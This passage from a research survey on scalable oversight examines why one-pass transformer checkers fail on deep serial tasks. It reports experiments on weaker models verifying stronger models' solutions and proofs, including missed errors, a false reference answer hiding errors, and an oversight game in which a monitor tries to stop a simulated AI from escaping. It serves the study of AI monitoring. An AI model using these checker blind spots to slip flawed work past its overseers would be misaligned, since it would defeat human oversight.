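Sensitivity also helps explain results on StateBench, introduced in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). The model reads a list of assignments to between 2 and 16 variables and has to give their final values. The lists contain up to 64,000 assignments, of four kinds.

| Assignment | Example | Class | Transformers trained on the task | Frontier models |
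|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | AC0 | Fail on much longer lists | Do well |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | AC0 | Fail on much longer lists | Do well |
| Increment | x = x + 5 | TC0 | Fail on much longer lists | Fall to chance |
| Copy or swap | x = y | NC1 | Don't fully learn it at training lengths | Fall to chance |

If TC0 ≠ NC1, an idealised log-precision transformer can track every kind except copies and swaps, which include the shuffle problem. The transformers tested had 275 million parameters and were trained on lists of 8 to 256 assignments. They did worst on copies and swaps, as the theory predicts. Even on the three kinds that the theory allows, the best solutions they learned began to fail at about ten times the training length. Recurrent networks trained on the same data handled all three kinds up to 64,000 assignments, so the data was good enough to learn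 from.

The frontier models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all released in September 2026. On increments and on copies and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The TC0 bound can't explain the failure on increments, which lie inside TC0. Sensitivity fits the results better. In a typical list of increments or swaps, changing a variable's value would alter the final result at about three quarters of the steps, compared with 8% for the two kinds of assignment that the models handled well.

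The researchers measured a set of short, ordinary Python functions and found that many were very sensitive and many were hardly sensitive at all. An overseer that checks code by tracing it without writing out the steps will therefore meet some of the hardest cases, and success on simple programs doesn't show that it can handle them.

### Serial depth in ordinary benchmarks

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, looked for a depth limit in standard test questions. He tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B on five benchmarks, once with room for a chain of thought and once with the answer limited to a few tokens, usually 32.

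On the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. On MMLU and ARC, which mostly test knowledge, it added 0 to 4.6 points. On programming, the effect ranged from a loss of 29 points for the smaller Qwen model to a gain of 23 for the larger one.

The next table sorts the MATH problems by the number of steps they need, estimated by counting equations. The figures are for Qwen-2.5-32B.

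| Estimated steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a chain | 45.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| With a chain | 88.3% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |

Memorised answers don't seem to explain the gap. When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems, a chain helped about as much as it had on the original problems.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of the theory. A chain gives the model more computation as well as a place to write intermediate results, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Also, nobody has proved that these benchmarks belong to particular complexity classes. Kurtulush assigned the classes by judgement, and his prediction that a chain would reduce accuracy on shallow tasks was wrong. Still, the pattern suggests that an overseer that must answer immediately will become less accurate as a trace skips more steps of a calculation.

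### Do limits for growing inputs matter at ordinary lengths?

The theorems concern growing inputs, so they may predict little about real models at ordinary input lengths. Kurtulush calculated how long a prompt would have to be for Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem about chained lookups to start applying to the models he tested. For the smaller Qwen model, the length was about 10^(10^34) tokens.

In experiments, however, accuracy can collapse at much shorter lengths. When He and colleagues trained small transformers without a chain of thought, the models' accuracy fell to the ceiling once a list of A5 shuffles was too long to track in one pass. For models with four layers, the limit was about 30 shuffles.

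Larger models also collapse at measurable points. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports results for two frontier models, Sol and Opus, on circuit problems of increasing depth.

| Depth | Sol | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

When they could run code, both models solved all ten shallow problems and remained far more accurate on deep ones than they were without tools. But these collapses don't have to come from a limit on circuit depth. A model that got each level right 97% of the time would solve 63% of the problems at depth 15, 2% at depth 127 and almost none at depth 255, which is close to what Opus did.

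Some models also stay accurate where one might expect them to collapse. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of simple deductions, such as "A implies B, B implies C". Most stayed at or near perfect accuracy up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, all five models tuned to give short direct answers were still perfect, while a small reasoning model fell to 70%. These results are compatible with the theory, since Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs only 32 layers to find connections among 128 points.

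The point at which a model's accuracy collapses can also depend on details that no theorem covers. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one frontier model counted items correctly up to about 317, apart from a few slips, and then failed within a narrow range. Another could count up to 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs, even though counting is in TC0 whatever the separator.

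The theorems are therefore a better guide to which kinds of work a one-pass overseer will eventually fail at than to the length at which it will fail. Developers have to measure that length on traces in the same format as those the overseer will judge.

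## How well do weaker models catch stronger models' errors in experiments?

In most oversight experiments, the checker reads an ordinary written solution and reasons about it at some length before giving a verdict. The one-pass limits don't apply to such a checker, and it can fail for many reasons that circuit theory doesn't cover.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to write and to check solutions. Fourteen were open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 language-reasoning problems. For each problem, all 15 models then judged eight solutions sampled from each model's attempts, half of them correct where possible.

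The study reports the share of right solutions that the checker accepts (the acceptance rate, or true positive rate) and the share of wrong solutions that it rejects (the rejection rate, or true negative rate). Suppose a checker sees 80 right solutions and 20 wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right solutions | 76 | 4 | Acceptance: 95% |
| 20 wrong solutions | 15 | 5 | Rejection: 25% |

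The checker gives 81 correct verdicts out of 100 but misses three quarters of the errors. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors it catches and the share of correct reasoning it accepts, is only 60%. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%.

Checkers rejected a much smaller share of wrong solutions when stronger models had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Harder problems don't explain the drop, because the comparison covers only problems that every solution-writing model got wrong at least once. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the checker accepts all its right solutions. If the checker rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 93% of the solutions it accepts are right. If it rejects only 17% of them, that figure is 83%, barely higher than the 80% without a check.

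Zhou and colleagues had another model search the wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These flaws were rarer in solutions written by stronger models. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason coherently from there.

Checkers accepted correct solutions more reliably on easy problems, but the rate at which they rejected wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. Many checkers solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct solutions contained a mistake in its own solution.

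This habit can make a checker worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one, so it rejects every right solution. When the author is wrong too, the two pick the same option half the time, so the checker rejects only half of the wrong solutions, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 25%.

Being better at solving problems helped checkers most on problems of medium difficulty. These are approximate results for mathematics.

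| Problems that the 15 models solve, on average | Checkers compared | Share they solve | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% of the time | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B | 40% and 60% | 70% for both |
| 40–50% of the time | A weaker model and Qwen3-32B | 50% and 80% | 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% of the time | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | Nearly all, for both | About 10 points apart |

In the last row, a model that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle error in another model's solution. Two models that reasoned at length before judging also caught fewer errors when stronger models wrote the solutions.

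The study counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so a checker can score well by solving the problem itself and ignoring the solution's reasoning.

### Finding the first wrong step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one task, checkers had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of a checker's success rates on correct and flawed solutions, so a checker that never finds an error gets zero.

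| Checker | Score for finding the first error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 |

Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on an older benchmark with easier problems and solutions written by weaker models. Its score here implies that it found the first error in about 1% of flawed solutions. The weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct.

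Finding the first error is also harder than judging individual steps in traces of agents using tools. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash-Preview labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in 65.8% of cases.

One reason is that an early mistake may look plausible until a later step depends on it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a checker will then flag the later step as the error if it compares each step only with earlier ones. Their method also tests whether each step supports the next one. This problem arises in ordinary prose when a step is vague or the checker can't test it exactly, but not in a shuffle trace, where each line has exactly one correct value given the line above.

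Newer models have the same difficulty. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight checkers 237 solutions to hard physics questions, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without a reference answer, the checkers' balanced accuracy ranged from 52.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reported errors in almost every solution, to 84.4% for Claude Fable 5. On average, the checkers identified the exact step of the first error in 26% of flawed solutions. That figure is somewhat noisy because the human experts and the AI panel that labelled the solutions agreed on the exact step only about half the time when both named one.

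Giving the checkers the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%, but a rule that only compared final answers with the correct one would have scored 88.8%. On the 24 solutions that had a right final answer but a faulty step, giving the checkers the correct answer did not detectably help.

Yeadon and colleagues then kept the wrong solutions unchanged but told seven of the checkers that each solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The rate at which these checkers reported errors was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. Fable 5 flagged 19% of the solutions, down from 83% when it had no reference answer. In 55% of the cases where a checker had previously named the exact faulty step, it now accepted the solution. These checkers could find the errors, so a lack of computational depth doesn't explain their failure.

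### Where weak checkers do well

Small models come much closer to large ones on competition proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two frontier models with four smaller open-weight ones on AI-written proofs that people had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or supplied a missing argument without reporting the gap.

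One prompt made use of this second habit by telling the checker to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. No single prompt caught every kind of error, so Naik and colleagues combined 12 calls using eight prompts and accepted a proof only if at least eight of the calls accepted it. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than both frontier models.

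In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts analyse 888 AI-written proofs of university-level theorems, then tested 11 checkers. A checker can correctly reject a proof for a bad reason, so the last column counts a rejection only if the checker's explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis.

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
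|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

On a subset of 31 problems, models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a proof, it was almost always because it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission as an error. A checker that fills in skipped steps may approve a broken proof, but one that objects to them rejects proofs that experts accept.

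After training, a small model judged proofs better than a larger one. Kong and colleagues used about 2,000 expert analyses and 1,200 repaired proofs to train a 35-billion-parameter model to judge proofs and explain its verdicts. On 94 held-out proofs, the harmonic mean of the rates at which it accepted correct proofs and rejected incorrect ones rose from 61.5% to 79.1%. This score rose to 82.1% when all eight separate runs had to accept a proof, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.6%. The comparison may overstate the trained model's advantage, because its training data may have included other proofs of the same theorems. The researchers also selected proofs that were hard for the original model to judge, which lowered its score before training.

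### Combining checkers of unequal quality

Counting every checker's vote equally wastes information when some checkers are much better than others. If checkers err independently, and each errs equally often on right and wrong answers, the best weight for a checker with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A checker that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so the better checker outweighs five of the weaker ones.

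Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimate these accuracies with very few labelled answers by measuring how often checkers agree. In a simplified version, a checker that is right with probability p has an advantage over guessing of 2p − 1. For two independent checkers, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their advantages. Suppose checkers A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. The products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A's advantage is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, without any labelled answers.

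One experiment used 33 checkers with 7 to 72 billion parameters to choose among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to each question. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten highly ranked checkers | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weighted combination of checkers | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

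The gains shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added checkers, because the checkers shared biases on hard questions. Some checkers were also as large as the model they were checking, so this was not oversight of a stronger model.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small 2025 model, chose among five attempts by the much stronger GPT-5.5 at command-line tasks. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%. A weak model can therefore improve a stronger one's results. But choosing the best of five attempts is easier than certifying one, since a choice succeeds whenever the attempt works, even if the checker can't explain why.

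### Varying the gap between overseer and overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the outcome depends on the difference in ability. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent, and rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H,

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

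An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins one game in 11. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models' answers.

They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger model, which then oversaw an even stronger one. The last column gives the chance that every stage succeeds when the strongest model is 400 general points above the first overseer.

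| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A judge decides between two debaters | Judges improve, debaters hardly do | 51.7% |
| Five villagers look for a hidden enemy | Both improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| A reviewer looks for a flaw planted in code | Both improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| A monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

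Intermediate stages help only if the game gives the overseer an advantage. Suppose ratings in the game rise one for one with general ability. If neither side has an advantage, oversight across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time in a single stage. Splitting the gap into two 200-point stages lowers this to 6%, because each stage succeeds 24% of the time and both must succeed. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one stage and 58% with two.

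These figures come from games that differ a lot from checking a trace. In the code game, stronger attackers did better mainly because their planted flaws worked more often, not because the flaws were harder to notice. The debate result varied by question set. On one of the four sets, neither more capable judges nor more capable debaters did much better.

### Which failures could come from serial depth?

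In the theory, the strength of the model that wrote a trace doesn't matter if the trace is complete and the checker tests every step exactly. The fall from 68% to 17% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment therefore means that the solutions were incomplete, the checker tested steps unreliably, or both. The study didn't measure how complete the solutions were.

The best evidence for a serial limit comes from Pandit and colleagues. When gpt-oss-20B reasoned longer before judging each step, its score rose from 59.7 to 70.9. A majority vote over up to 16 short attempts did not meaningfully improve the score. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking is inherently sequential, but a complete trace can be checked in parallel, so this explanation works only if the steps leave some serial work unwritten. Alternatively, the model may read less carefully at its low-effort setting, in which case repeated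 attempts would miss the same errors.

Some errors clearly involved missing justification. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one value, and a 36-billion-parameter checker accepted the step. Noticing this gap takes hardly any serial computation, as with noticing the omissions in moral arguments described earlier.

The table compares the main findings with their possible causes.

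| Finding | Possible causes | Could limited serial depth contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning helps but repeated short attempts don't | Unwritten work, careless reading | Yes |
| Checkers miss more errors by stronger authors | Unwritten work, coherent and persuasive text | Possibly, but nobody has separated the causes |
| Checkers reject right answers to hard problems | Missing knowledge or skill, too little reasoning | Possibly |
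| A false reference answer hides errors | Trust in the prompt | No, since the same checkers had found many of these errors |
| Training on expert analyses improves the same model | Poor training beforehand | Not for the errors it learned to catch, if it reasons no longer than before |
| Different prompts used in parallel find more errors | Poor use of existing abilities | Not for the additional errors, since parallel calls add no depth |

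Pandit and colleagues also found that the three models that wrote the steps judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weak evidence that checking is easier than solving, because a checker that marks every step as correct will be right about exactly the share that was written correctly. Even a slight ability to spot errors would raise its score above that share.

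*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested a method closer to the theory, in which GPT-5.4 mini checks a proof in separate blocks. On the proofs from Pandit and colleagues, this method and a baseline caught every marked error in about the same number of proofs, but the method did better on a set of research papers. The comparison varies how the checker reads a proof but doesn't isolate the effect of skipped steps.

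A direct test would vary only the amount of unwritten work. Researchers could take long lists of A5 shuffles and write each trace in a fixed template, once correctly and once with a single false line followed by valid steps. They would then delete lines to create gaps of different widths, always keeping the false line. The problem, the error, the wording, the checker and its token budget would stay the same. The prompt would define every shuffle, so missing knowledge could not explain the checker's mistakes, and the template would prevent persuasive wording. To rule out poor training, they would first confirm that the checker judges complete traces and traces with narrow gaps well.

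They would also need a control task with the same format and gaps but no serial work, such as adding numbers modulo 60. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a one-pass checker's accuracy on the shuffles should fall towards chance as the gaps widen, while a checker trained equally well on the sums need not lose accuracy. Letting the checker write more tokens as the gaps widen should restore its accuracy on the shuffles, but taking a vote over many one-pass checks should not.
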